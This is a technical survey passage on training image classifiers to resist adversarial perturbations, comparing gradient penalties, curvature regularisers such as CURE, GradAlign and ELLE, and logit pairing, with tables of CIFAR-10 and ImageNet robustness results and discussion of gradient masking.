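In a deep network, changing the weights in one layer switches units on and off in all the layers above it. With ReLU, each switch makes the input gradient jump, and the calculated derivatives omit these jumps. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* gives the extreme case of a ReLU classifier that works on features computed by an earlier network. Penalising the classifier's gradient with respect to those features gives the earlier network no training signal. Penalising the loss gradient retains some signal through the class probabilities, but a step that should lower the penalty may still raise it. Rodríguez-Muñoz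 and colleagues conclude that, with ReLU, gradient descent is not guaranteed to work on this objective.

Etmann argued that the jumps cause little trouble in practice. The ResNet-50 result is strong evidence against this for heavy penalties, though the claim may still hold for milder ones. Finlay and Oberman kept reasonable clean accuracy on ImageNet with a different form of the penalty. Their penalty compares the loss at two nearby points, so it includes the effect of any units that switch between those points, which may have helped.

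### The optimiser and the warm-up

Smooth activations were necessary, but accuracy still collapsed if the optimiser was not adaptive or the initial learning rate was too high. An adaptive optimiser such as Adam scales the step for each weight according to the recent size of that weight's gradient.

The penalty is very large at first. For publicly available Swin-B networks, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient averaged 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. A network that starts from ordinary weights therefore has to reduce its gradient about a hundredfold, and most of the change happens early. With fixed scaling, a step size that suits the end of training would be far too large at the beginning. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues started with a learning rate of 0.00001 and increased both the learning rate and the weight of the penalty over the first five passes through the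 data. They also used half the peak learning rate of the adversarial recipe. They suggest that earlier groups may have missed good results because of such settings, which is plausible, but they didn't rerun the earlier methods to check.

### Smoothness or low curvature?

GELU and SiLU are both smooth and gently curved. Their largest second derivatives are about 0.8 and 0.5, whereas the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point. The ResNet-50 experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two properties, because it included no activation that was smooth but sharply curved. Two studies of adversarial training do separate them, but neither tests a gradient penalty.

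The first is by Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. For a network with one hidden layer and score f(x) = w₂·σ(W₁x), they write the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input as

W₁ᵀ diag(σ″(W₁x) ⊙ w₂) W₁,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The activation's second derivative σ″ multiplies every term, so for fixed weights a more sharply curved activation allows the input gradient to change faster.

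They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten-step PGD at 8/255 and tested them with twenty steps. Such networks often show robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images but falls on the test images.

| Activation | Largest second derivative | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Test images, best stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
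| LiSHT, z·tanh(z) | 2 | 92.27% | 47.21% | 50.31% |
| ReLU | unbounded | 82.46% | 49.25% | 51.06% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 65.45% | 49.31% | 50.15% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 56.15% | 48.91% | 49.41% |

LiSHT is smooth but overfitted more than ReLU. Leaky ReLU, which has a kink but a smaller change of slope, overfitted much less. With a slope of 0.5 for negative inputs, the gap in accuracy between training and test images was 4 points, compared with 33 for ReLU. So smoothness itself does not prevent overfitting in adversarial training. But low curvature mostly reduced accuracy on the training images and did not improve the best result on the test images.

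Too little curvature is also harmful. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) varied the largest second derivative of three families of smooth activations from below 1 to about 50. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 peaked when this maximum was between 4 and 10, for two network designs and three kinds of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with a maximum of 7 reached 54.79% under AutoAttack, compared with 51.69% with GELU and 51.37% with ReLU. They ran each setting only once, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, but the gain of about three points over GELU and ReLU is probably real.

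The two studies' accuracy figures are consistent, although the studies seem to disagree. Singla and colleagues also tested z/(1 + e^(−βz)), whose largest second derivative is β/2. Robust test accuracy at the end of training rose from 45.24% at β = 0.5 to 50.63% at β = 10, where the largest second derivative is 5, within the range that Yu and colleagues recommend. Test accuracy is higher at moderate curvature, even though low curvature gives a smaller gap between training and test images.

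The best value could be different for gradient penalties. As the bend gets sharper, fewer units are close enough to it to give training a useful signal, so gradient penalties would probably work best with a gentler bend than adversarial training does. Nobody has yet tested this on ImageNet with an adjustable activation.

### The slope away from the original image

On unaltered validation images, the ℓ2 norm of the loss gradient averages 0.31 for both the penalised and the adversarially trained Swin-B networks, compared with 28.7 after ordinary training. Their average curvature is also similar, at 0.79 and 0.75. From these local measurements alone, one would expect the two networks to be about equally robust.

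To compare the penalised network with the adversarially trained one, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues moved 1,000 images step by step towards versions altered by a five-step PGD attack. The penalised network had the lower loss close to the original images. Further along, its gradient and curvature rose much more than those of the adversarially trained network, and its loss became higher. The earlier kinked function has the same weakness.

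Ten further passes penalising the gradient at images with random noise added raised robust accuracy by about 0.4 points. Starting instead from the adversarially trained network and penalising the gradient at attacked images for one pass raised robust accuracy by a similar amount, to 56.49%, but lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points.

### Checks for gradient masking

A method that shrinks gradients could simply leave attacks without a useful direction, so the 51.58% figure needs more support than usual. AutoAttack provides some of it, because one of its four attacks uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 changes per image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also made several checks of their own:

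- Doubling the number of steps in the gradient-based attacks fooled the network on only 0.02% more of the images, and adding attacks with other loss functions on 0.08% more.
- Accuracy was 63.59% on examples made for the adversarially trained network, but about 54% when PGD used the penalised network's own gradients. With masked gradients, one would expect the borrowed examples to work better.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget increased.

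Together these make severe masking unlikely. They do not certify any image, however, since a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed.

### Gradients that follow edges

In robust networks, the input gradient looks like a faint drawing of the image, while in ordinary networks it looks like noise. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured this by comparing the gradient's size at each pixel with the strength of the edges there. On logarithmic scales, the correlation was −0.44 for the ordinary Swin-B and +0.57 for both robust ones.

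They then tested whether edge-like gradients cause robustness or merely accompany it. They replaced the penalty on the gradient's size with a reward for aligning the gradient of a likely class's score with the edge map, treating both as vectors of pixel values. The resulting network had 76.80% clean accuracy and 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. The latter is about 60% of what adversarial training achieved, although the training objective included no attacks.

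Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness, and hope that someone can design a network that relies on edges from the start. Their failed attempts suggest a narrower conclusion. When they aligned only the absolute values of the gradient with the edges, training succeeded and the gradients did follow the edges, but the network was not robust. The gradient's sign flipped rapidly from pixel to pixel, which the absolute values concealed. The successful version rules this out because an edge map has no negative entries. So it may be the smoothness of the gradient across the image, more than its resemblance to edges, that gives the protection. (A third version, which aligned the gradient of the loss, never converged.)

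A network can also have image-like gradients and still classify images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust networks, including two trained by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training and gradient penalties don't directly control how a network classifies these images, because the images were not small alterations of photographs.

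### ImageNet robustness in 2026

The same study independently tested the penalised networks, without a new training run. Reznik and colleagues measured accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 on 1,000 ImageNet validation images. Swin-L, a larger version of Swin-B, has about 197 million weights.

| Network | Training | Clean images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Gradient penalty | 79.1% | 53.1% |
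| Swin-B | Best adversarially trained version tested | 77.6% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L | Gradient penalty | 79.6% | 55.5% |
| Swin-L | Best adversarially trained version tested | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The Swin-B result supports the original figure, since an estimate from 1,000 images can easily be off by a point or two. But the penalty benefited less from the larger network. With Swin-L, it trailed the best adversarial training by almost seven points at practically the same clean accuracy. The training recipes differed, so the penalty may not be the only cause.

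A small-image experiment in the 2024 paper looks weaker beside later work. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an 18-layer network trained with the penalty reached 77.74% clean and 39.60% robust accuracy, against 69.81% and 42.05% with the paper's own adversarial training. That baseline was poor, since Yu and colleagues got 85.23% and 51.37% from a similar network with ReLU and a more elaborate form of adversarial training. Their results are about 7 points higher than the penalty's on clean images and 12 points higher under attack.

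Other recent results on gradient penalties are mixed. *DREG* (2026) proposes penalising the derivatives of each layer separately, because a network can have a moderate overall gradient while one layer amplifies changes and another cancels them. In its tests, a penalty on the squared loss gradient consistently did worse. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* reports an alternative that needs less computation and passes a similar transfer check for masking, but for inputs of only 784 values. Computation is also an obstacle for penalties on second derivatives. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, estimate that these penalties require about four times as much as ordinary training. They add that smoother activations may bring little to vision transformers, which already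 use GELU. Their experiments concern the stability of explanations for a network's decisions, not of the decisions.

RobustBench, the usual reference for the state of the art, publicly ranks robust image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In July 2026, Bunzel counted 30 ImageNet networks on it, with an average robust accuracy of 46.69% at 4/255. The best was an adversarially trained Swin-L with MeanSparse, an added step that suppresses small variations in its internal features. It had 62.12% robust and 78.80% clean accuracy, while the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reached 91.0% on clean images.

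Even the 62.12% may be too high. MeanSparse also produced the CIFAR-10 network with the record 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench now lists that network at 73.10%, after an attack adapted to the added step found more adversarial examples.

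## Penalising curvature

A gradient penalty controls the slope of the loss at the training image but not at nearby points. Curvature penalties are meant to keep the slope from changing within the perturbation budget.

### What a gradient penalty misses

For a small change δ, the loss is approximately

loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where g is the input gradient and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the input. A gradient penalty reduces g·δ but has no direct effect on the last term, which grows with the square of the length of δ.

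Suppose a two-class classifier has a loss of 0.19 at some image. The decision changes when the loss reaches log 2, about 0.69, so an attacker has to raise the loss by 0.5. If the gradient has length 0.2 and there is no curvature, this takes a change to the image of length 2.5. If the loss also curves upwards along the gradient with a second derivative of 1, a change of length 0.82 is enough. Removing the gradient would only increase that distance to 1.00, while halving the curvature would increase it to 1.07.

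### Bounds on the attack distance

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, turned this reasoning into bounds for a two-class problem. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to change the decision. The eigenvalues of H are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions. Let ν be the largest of them, assumed positive, and u the unit vector in its direction. The length r of the smallest successful ℓ2 change then satisfies

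(√(‖g‖² + 2νc) − ‖g‖) / ν ≤ r ≤ (√((g·u)² + 2νc) − |g·u|) / ν.

The lower bound holds because a change of length r can raise the loss by at most ‖g‖r + νr²/2, and this must reach c for an attack to succeed. The upper bound comes from an attacker who moves only along u, with the sign chosen to raise the loss. The loss then rises by |g·u|r + νr²/2, and setting this equal to c and solving for r gives the length of a successful attack.

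The bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. On CIFAR-10, the cosine of the angle between the gradient and u averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning, compared with about 0.02 for random directions. In the example above, the attack distance is between 0.82 and 0.92 if the cosine is 0.43, and between 0.82 and 0.84 if it is 0.90.

The lower bound has the same form as the curvature guarantee of Weng and colleagues, which requires a limit on the curvature throughout the neighbourhood. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead use only the curvature at the image and assume that the quadratic approximation is exact. Their bounds therefore apply to the approximation, and a real network may depart from it. For example, the earlier kinked classifier, whose lead is flat up to 0.1 and then falls with slope 10, has zero gradient and zero curvature at x = 0.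 Its quadratic approximation is constant and never reaches a decision boundary, although the classifier's actual boundary is only 0.2 away.

The same problem affects every ReLU network, because its scores have no curvature except at the kinks. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore measured how much the gradient changed over a finite step. They found that fine-tuning a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples greatly reduced the largest curvatures at 100 test images and made simple attacks almost as effective as complex ones. At 4/255 on CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network's accuracy was 61.0% under one-step FGSM and 56.9% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 38.0% and 0.2% for the original network.

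### CURE

To find out whether lower curvature causes robustness or merely accompanies it, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalised curvature directly, without training on attacked images. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds four steps to ordinary training:

1. Compute the loss gradient at the image.
2. Take the signs of its entries and scale the resulting vector to length 1, which gives a direction z.
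3. Move the image a distance h along z and compute the gradient there.
4. Add λ‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖² to the loss.

The difference between the gradients, divided by h, approximates Hz, the rate at which the gradient changes along z. Averaging ‖Hz‖² over random Gaussian directions would give the sum of H's squared eigenvalues. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, only a few of the eigenvalues are large, and each extra direction needs another backward pass. CURE instead uses the gradient's signs to set z, because earlier work had found high curvature near the gradient direction.

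They fine-tuned trained networks for 20 passes through the data, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. The paper gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255, where h = 1.5 moves each pixel by only 0.03, far below the budget of 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, it would move each pixel by about 7/255, which fits much better with their stated aim of measuring larger-scale changes. It is worth checking which scale applies before implementing CURE.

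| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, ordinary training | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| Wide ResNet, CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| Wide ResNet, adversarial training | 87.3% | 45.8% |

The abstract describes CURE as "on par with adversarial training", but the gap between them was 4 to 7 points. The rise from zero is still good evidence that reducing curvature makes a network harder to fool. Neither of two attacks gave results that suggest gradient masking, since 100 steps of PGD lowered the wide network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that uses no gradients lowered it less, to 44.5%.

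Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, tested CURE against a stronger attack. The attack is optimised to raise the score of each incorrect class in turn above that of the correct class, using 200 steps and 20 random starts. They tested a published CURE network and retrained networks with CURE and with adversarial training, using softplus units and a better learning-rate schedule. The last row of the table shows their own method.

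| CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Clean images | 20-step attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE, published network | 80.76% | 39.76% | 37.57% |
| CURE, retrained | 84.31% | 48.56% | 45.43% |
| Adversarial training, retrained | 85.11% | 56.76% | 48.79% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 86.83% | 54.24% | 51.13% |

The retrained CURE network lost 3 points under the stronger attack and the adversarially trained network lost 8, which narrowed the gap between them from 8 points to 3. The weaker attack had therefore inflated the measured robustness of the adversarially trained network more than that of the CURE network.

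### Local linearity regularisation

CURE compares the gradients at two points, while Qin and colleagues search the whole budget for the point where a straight-line prediction of the loss fails worst. Their measure is

γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |loss(x + δ) − loss(x) − δ·∇loss(x)|.

Adding and subtracting the straight-line prediction gives, for every δ within the budget,

|loss(x + δ) − loss(x)| ≤ |δ·∇loss(x)| + γ(ε, x).

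The rise in the loss is therefore at most the rise the gradient predicts plus γ, the worst error in that prediction. Unlike the quadratic bounds, this inequality involves no approximation, so the exact value of γ would give a certificate. The gradient term is at most ε‖∇loss(x)‖₁, so if loss(x) + ε‖∇loss(x)‖₁ + γ is below log 2, the correct class has probability above one half for every perturbation within the budget.

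Nobody can compute γ exactly for a large network in reasonable time, so Qin and colleagues approximate it. They start from a random point within the budget and take a few gradient steps that increase the departure from the straight line, ending at a point δ*. Training minimises a weighted sum of the loss, the departure at δ*, and |δ*·∇loss(x)|.

Penalising only the departure γ gives much of the benefit of penalising both terms. For cross-entropy, Qin and colleagues show that the gradient term, |δ·∇loss(x)|, is at most √(2(γ + e)/p), where p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation. This is because cross-entropy is itself a curved function of the scores. In a two-class model whose scores are linear in the input, the second derivative of the loss along the gradient is p(1 − p) times the squared slope of the lead, so a steep slope also produces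 curvature. Without the gradient term, accuracy under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 fell only from 51.13% to 49.38%. On ImageNet, however, leaving the term out lowered accuracy by almost 6 points.

For ImageNet they trained a 152-layer residual network and attacked the first 1,000 test images.

| ImageNet at 4/255 | Steps per batch | Clean images | Under attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
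| Local linearity regularisation | 2 | 72.7% | 47.0% | 7 h |
| Adversarial training | 30 | 69.2% | 39.7% | 36 h |

Both networks trained on 128 of Google's TPU processor cores. The difference in robust accuracy is too large to be chance. Qin and colleagues did not run their strongest attack here, because trying 1,000 classes could take days on 50 graphics cards. On CIFAR-10 that attack reduced accuracy more for adversarial training than for their method, so leaving it out probably didn't favour their method. At 16/255 the advantage disappeared, and their network had 6.1% accuracy under attack and 51.2% on clean images, compared with 6.3% and 64.1% for adversarial training.

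Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the search. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with only the departure term had 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack with two search steps, but 1.6% with one. Adversarial training with one or two steps had zero accuracy. But the two-step baseline was weak. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion later chose the step size more carefully and got 48.43% from two-step training on a smaller network, under a 50-step PGD attack.

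### Catastrophic overfitting

Zero accuracy under PGD after one-step adversarial training usually indicates catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness during training. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM at 8/255, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the collapse in finer detail and found that it took about 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A running average of the network's recent weights stayed robust throughout. Pan then moved the weights in a straight line from this average to the collapsed network. The training loss changed by at most 7.5% along the way, but more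 than two thirds of the robustness disappeared, so minimising that loss does almost nothing to push the weights back towards the robust average.

After the collapse, accuracy under a weak three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, so the network would have looked more robust than before. This is gradient masking, and it is why a few PGD steps are not a reliable check for catastrophic overfitting.

A common remedy is to start the FGSM step from a random point within the budget. Andriushchenko and Flammarion showed that this helps mainly because it shortens the average change to the input, which shrinks the second-order term. With early stopping in both cases, ordinary FGSM with its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 reached 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for the random start. A random start also only delays the failure to larger budgets, since training worked up to 9/255 but robust accuracy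 was zero at 10/255.

### GradAlign

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead penalised changes in the gradient's direction. Their penalty, GradAlign, is

1 − cos(∇loss(x), ∇loss(x + η)),

where η is random noise drawn uniformly from within the budget, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The penalty is zero if the gradient keeps its direction throughout the budget, which is the case in which FGSM works. Multiplying the gradient by a constant has no effect on the penalty, so GradAlign does not directly reduce sensitivity. It keeps the one-step attack honest, and training on the attacked images then makes the network robust.

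They also combined FGSM training with a penalty on the squared gradient length and with CURE. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 50 steps of PGD with ten restarts, averaged over five training runs.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM alone | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with gradient-length penalty | 46.69% | 13.64% |
| FGSM with CURE | 47.25% | 25.38% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | 47.58% | 28.88% |
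| Ten-step PGD training | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At 8/255 all three penalties prevented the collapse. At 16/255 the gradient-length penalty became unreliable, with a standard deviation of 11 points across runs, while CURE and GradAlign remained stable. This is consistent with the second-order approximation, in which the slope at the image predicts the loss less accurately as the budget grows. AutoAttack lowered GradAlign's figures to 44.54% and 20.56%.

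GradAlign brings no benefit when there is no collapse to prevent. On ImageNet, FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, and adding GradAlign changed robust accuracy by less than a point. Its main drawback is that double backpropagation makes training about three times as slow as FGSM alone.

### ELLE

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, removed that cost with a penalty, ELLE, that uses only values of the loss. They draw two random points x_a and x_b within the budget around a training image and a random number α between 0 and 1, and mark the point x_c = (1 − α)x_a + αx_b on the line between them. The penalty is

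|loss(x_c) − (1 − α) loss(x_a) − α loss(x_b)|².

If the loss is linear between the two points, its value at x_c is the weighted average of its values at the ends and the penalty is zero. For a smooth loss, the difference inside the bars is approximately −α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative along x_b − x_a. For example, the function x² has second derivative 2. With end points 0 and 1 and α = ½, its value in the middle is 0.25 and the average of its values at the ends is 0.5, so the difference is −0.25, matching the formula.

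A variant, ELLE-A, leaves the penalty off until the departure from linearity is more than two standard deviations above its average so far. It then applies the penalty at full weight and gradually reduces that weight again. Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared both versions with the earlier penalties on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Clean, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Clean, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 |
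|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity regularisation | 75.02% | 42.18% | 42.81% | 16.92% |
| CURE | 77.74% | 43.60% | 52.49% | 18.25% |
| GradAlign | 80.50% | 44.66% | 44.35% | 17.46% |
| ELLE | 80.13% | 42.78% | 59.73% | 18.28% |
| ELLE-A | 79.81% | 44.32% | 59.21% | 18.03% |
| Ten-step PGD training | 79.11% | 46.95% | 59.64% | 24.77% |

ELLE and ELLE-A took less than half as long as the earlier penalties. At 16/255, their robust accuracy was about the same as CURE's, and their clean accuracy was about 7 points higher. All the penalties were more than 6 points behind PGD training at that budget. Local linearity regularisation did worse than CURE in this comparison, but Qin and colleagues had found the opposite. They used a larger network and ten search steps on CIFAR-10, whereas Abad Rocamora and colleagues compared local linearity regularisation as a one-step method.

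### Comparisons from 2026

Two papers from 2026 report mixed results on how reliable these penalties are. *SORA* compares 11 earlier one-step methods, including GradAlign and ELLE, on six data sets. It uses one published configuration of each method for all six. Many methods that worked on CIFAR-10 lost much of their robustness on medical images. ELLE was among the few that remained robust there, but it needed considerably more time or memory than the fastest methods.

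The paper's own method, also called SORA, adds no penalty and adjusts the length of the attack instead. One-step training already computes the gradient g at the start of the attack and can obtain the gradient g′ at the attacked image almost for free. With s for the signs of g, the step length is

α₀ / (1 − s·g′/‖g‖₁),

where α₀ is a small constant. If the loss is linear, g′ equals g, the denominator is zero and the method uses its maximum step. If the slope falls along the way, the step gets shorter, so the attack is less likely to jump over a peak in the loss. SORA applies this length to the next batch and varies it randomly from one input value to another.

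On the medical data set PathMNIST, SORA reached 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. N-FGSM, which adds stronger random noise before the FGSM step, reached 1.90%. The difference was much smaller on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where SORA reached 18.56% and N-FGSM 15.52%. Removing the curvature-based step length lowered SORA's accuracy under ten-step PGD on PathMNIST from 45.56% to 17.23%.

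In a separate benchmark listed by Pan, GradAlign averaged 47.99% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with little variation between runs. ELLE averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25 points, so at least one run must have lost most of its robustness. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder data set, ELLE was stable and scored slightly higher than GradAlign, at 18.81% against 17.87%. Pan's own remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out images drops by more than 8 points. Combined with penalties on the difference between clean and attacked scores, it reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10. Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% with about twice the computation.

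### Does low curvature imply robustness?

CURE's results show that reducing curvature can make a network more robust, but low curvature at an image doesn't imply that the image is safe. In the earlier linear two-class model, with a lead of 2.2 and slope 2, the decision boundary is 1.10 away and the second derivative of the loss is 0.1 × 0.9 × 2² = 0.36. Multiplying all the scores by five shrinks the second derivative to 0.0017 without moving the boundary, just as it shrinks the loss gradient.

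Measuring over a finite distance helps only if the distance and direction are right. Take the kinked classifier with its corner rounded by a softplus of constant 100. At the training point, which is 0.2 from the boundary, CURE's penalty before multiplying by λ is 0.0003 with a step of h = 0.05 and about 14 with h = 0.15. A network could therefore keep the penalty small by holding its gradient steady over the distance h and changing it just beyond.

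A search can also miss the bend. With the original sharp corner and a budget of 0.2, the true value of γ at x = 0 is 0.38. But the loss is flat from −0.2 to 0.1, which is three quarters of the interval, and a gradient search that starts there has no slope to follow and returns zero. More random starts would soon solve this one-dimensional problem, but in a large network nobody knows how many starts are enough. A weak search can fail badly. Qin and colleagues trained a network with one search step, and it kept only 1.6% accuracy.

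ELLE and GradAlign sample random points, which makes them poor at detecting curvature confined to a few directions. If only one of 3,072 eigenvalues is large, the average curvature along a random direction is 3,072 times smaller than along the worst one. Both penalties can still counter catastrophic overfitting because it distorts the loss along random directions too. In the small network where Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced catastrophic overfitting to a single filter, that filter strongly amplified random noise.

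Low curvature may not be necessary either. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) reports experiments with a simple network in which high local linearity seemed sufficient to prevent catastrophic overfitting but was not required.

Measurements across the budget are more informative than measurements at the image. The penalised and adversarially trained Swin-B networks of Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked alike at the original images. On ELLE's measure, which is taken across the budget, both were about a hundred times closer to linear than an ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network, which was also more robust, was clearly closer than the penalised one. This measure too is an average over sampled points, so it does not bound the curvature elsewhere in the budget.

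## Penalising changes in the output

ELLE avoids second derivatives by comparing loss values at three points. Two older methods, logit pairing (2018) and TRADES (2019), also avoid them by comparing the network's outputs at two inputs. The second input usually comes from an attack on the first. Logit pairing lost almost all of its reported robustness on ImageNet within months, when other researchers ran longer attacks. TRADES's reported robustness on CIFAR-10 fell by about three percentage points, and the method became a standard baseline.

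### Logit pairing

Adversarial training teaches a network to give an attacked image the right label, but nothing in the loss links that image to the particular original it came from. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added this link by minimising

J + λ · (1/m) Σ_i ‖f(x_i) − f(x̃_i)‖₂²,

where J is the loss on a batch of m clean images and their attacked versions, and x̃_i is the attacked version of x_i. If an image has scores 5, 3 and −1 and its attacked version has scores 4, 3.5 and −1, the squared distance is 1.25.

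Clean logit pairing is a variant that takes less computation because it involves no attack. It compares the scores of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes. Kannan and colleagues included it as a control and were surprised that it seemed to make networks robust. They suspected that it worked by making the scores smaller, so they also tried penalising the size of the scores directly, which they called logit squeezing. On MNIST, a network trained with squeezing and random noise had 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training and about 25% for noise alone. But neither penalty compares an image with its neighbours, and shrinking all the scores does not move the decision boundary.

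The main claim was about accuracy on ImageNet under attacks that could change the image by up to 16/255, eight times the change that Finlay and Oberman's network could partly withstand. The attacks were targeted, which means each was designed to produce one particular wrong class. Accuracy was 27.9% with adversarial logit pairing, 3.9% with adversarial training alone, and 1.5% for the best earlier defence.

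However, Kannan and colleagues' attacks took at most ten steps, each changing a pixel by at most 2/255. They could therefore move a pixel by at most 20/255, which is less than the 32/255 from one edge of the budget to the other.

### Longer attacks and more starting points

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy substantially. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class for 98.6% of the images. When any wrong class counted as a success, accuracy was 0.1%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other networks, which they had not released.

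In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three penalties on several data sets. They first searched for the attack's best step size and number of steps, then restarted it from many random points. They counted an image as robust only if every attempt failed. The table gives accuracy at perturbation sizes of 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

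| Network | Default PGD | Longer PGD, one start | Longer PGD, many starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial logit pairing | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

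The two penalties that need little computation gave almost no protection. Adversarial logit pairing held up on MNIST, even in a network whose cross-entropy loss used only clean images. On CIFAR-10 it beat adversarial training by 3.4 points, but its accuracy was still only 10.7% at this large budget. Adding it to full adversarial training lowered accuracy on MNIST from 88.0% to 85.7%. On Tiny ImageNet the same combination gained 0.2 points under attack and lost 4.2 on clean images. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the small gains were real robustness or an effect of harder attack conditions.

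The training attack may have caused part of the trouble on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that Kannan and colleagues trained on targeted examples, which don't generally have the highest loss within the budget. Mosbach and colleagues' results support this objection. On Tiny ImageNet, a network trained on a mixture of clean and attacked images had 17.9% accuracy when the training attack could aim for any wrong class, and 9.4% when it aimed for the least likely one.

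### Gradient masking

The accuracy under default PGD was too high because the penalties had changed the loss around each image in a way that stalled the attack. For example, suppose an image has a single value, x = 0, and the budget is 0.2. The correct class leads by 1 at the image. As x increases, the lead dips to 0.9 at x = 0.05, climbs back to 1 at 0.1, and then falls to −1 at 0.2. As x decreases, the lead rises steadily to 1.4 at −0.2.

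A PGD attack with steps of 0.01 that starts anywhere to the left of 0.1 ends in the dip at 0.05, where the network's answer is still correct. It succeeds only if it starts in the quarter of the allowed range to the right of 0.1. Longer steps also help the attack, since a step of 0.1 from x = 0.03 lands at 0.13, past 0.1.

The pairing penalty can also miss large changes in the output. If the two class scores are plus and minus half the lead, the squared distance between the scores at the image and those in the dip is 0.005, while the squared distance between the scores at the image and those at x = 0.2 is 2. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by flattening the scores throughout the perturbation budget or by creating dips that trap the attack.

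Plots of the loss around test images showed this kind of distortion. Mosbach and colleagues found many local maxima of the loss, where an attack can get stuck. For some images, only a few of 10,000 starting points led to a high loss. Engstrom and colleagues found that the ImageNet network's loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an undefended network's, and low close to the image. Attacks on this network needed more steps but eventually succeeded just as often.

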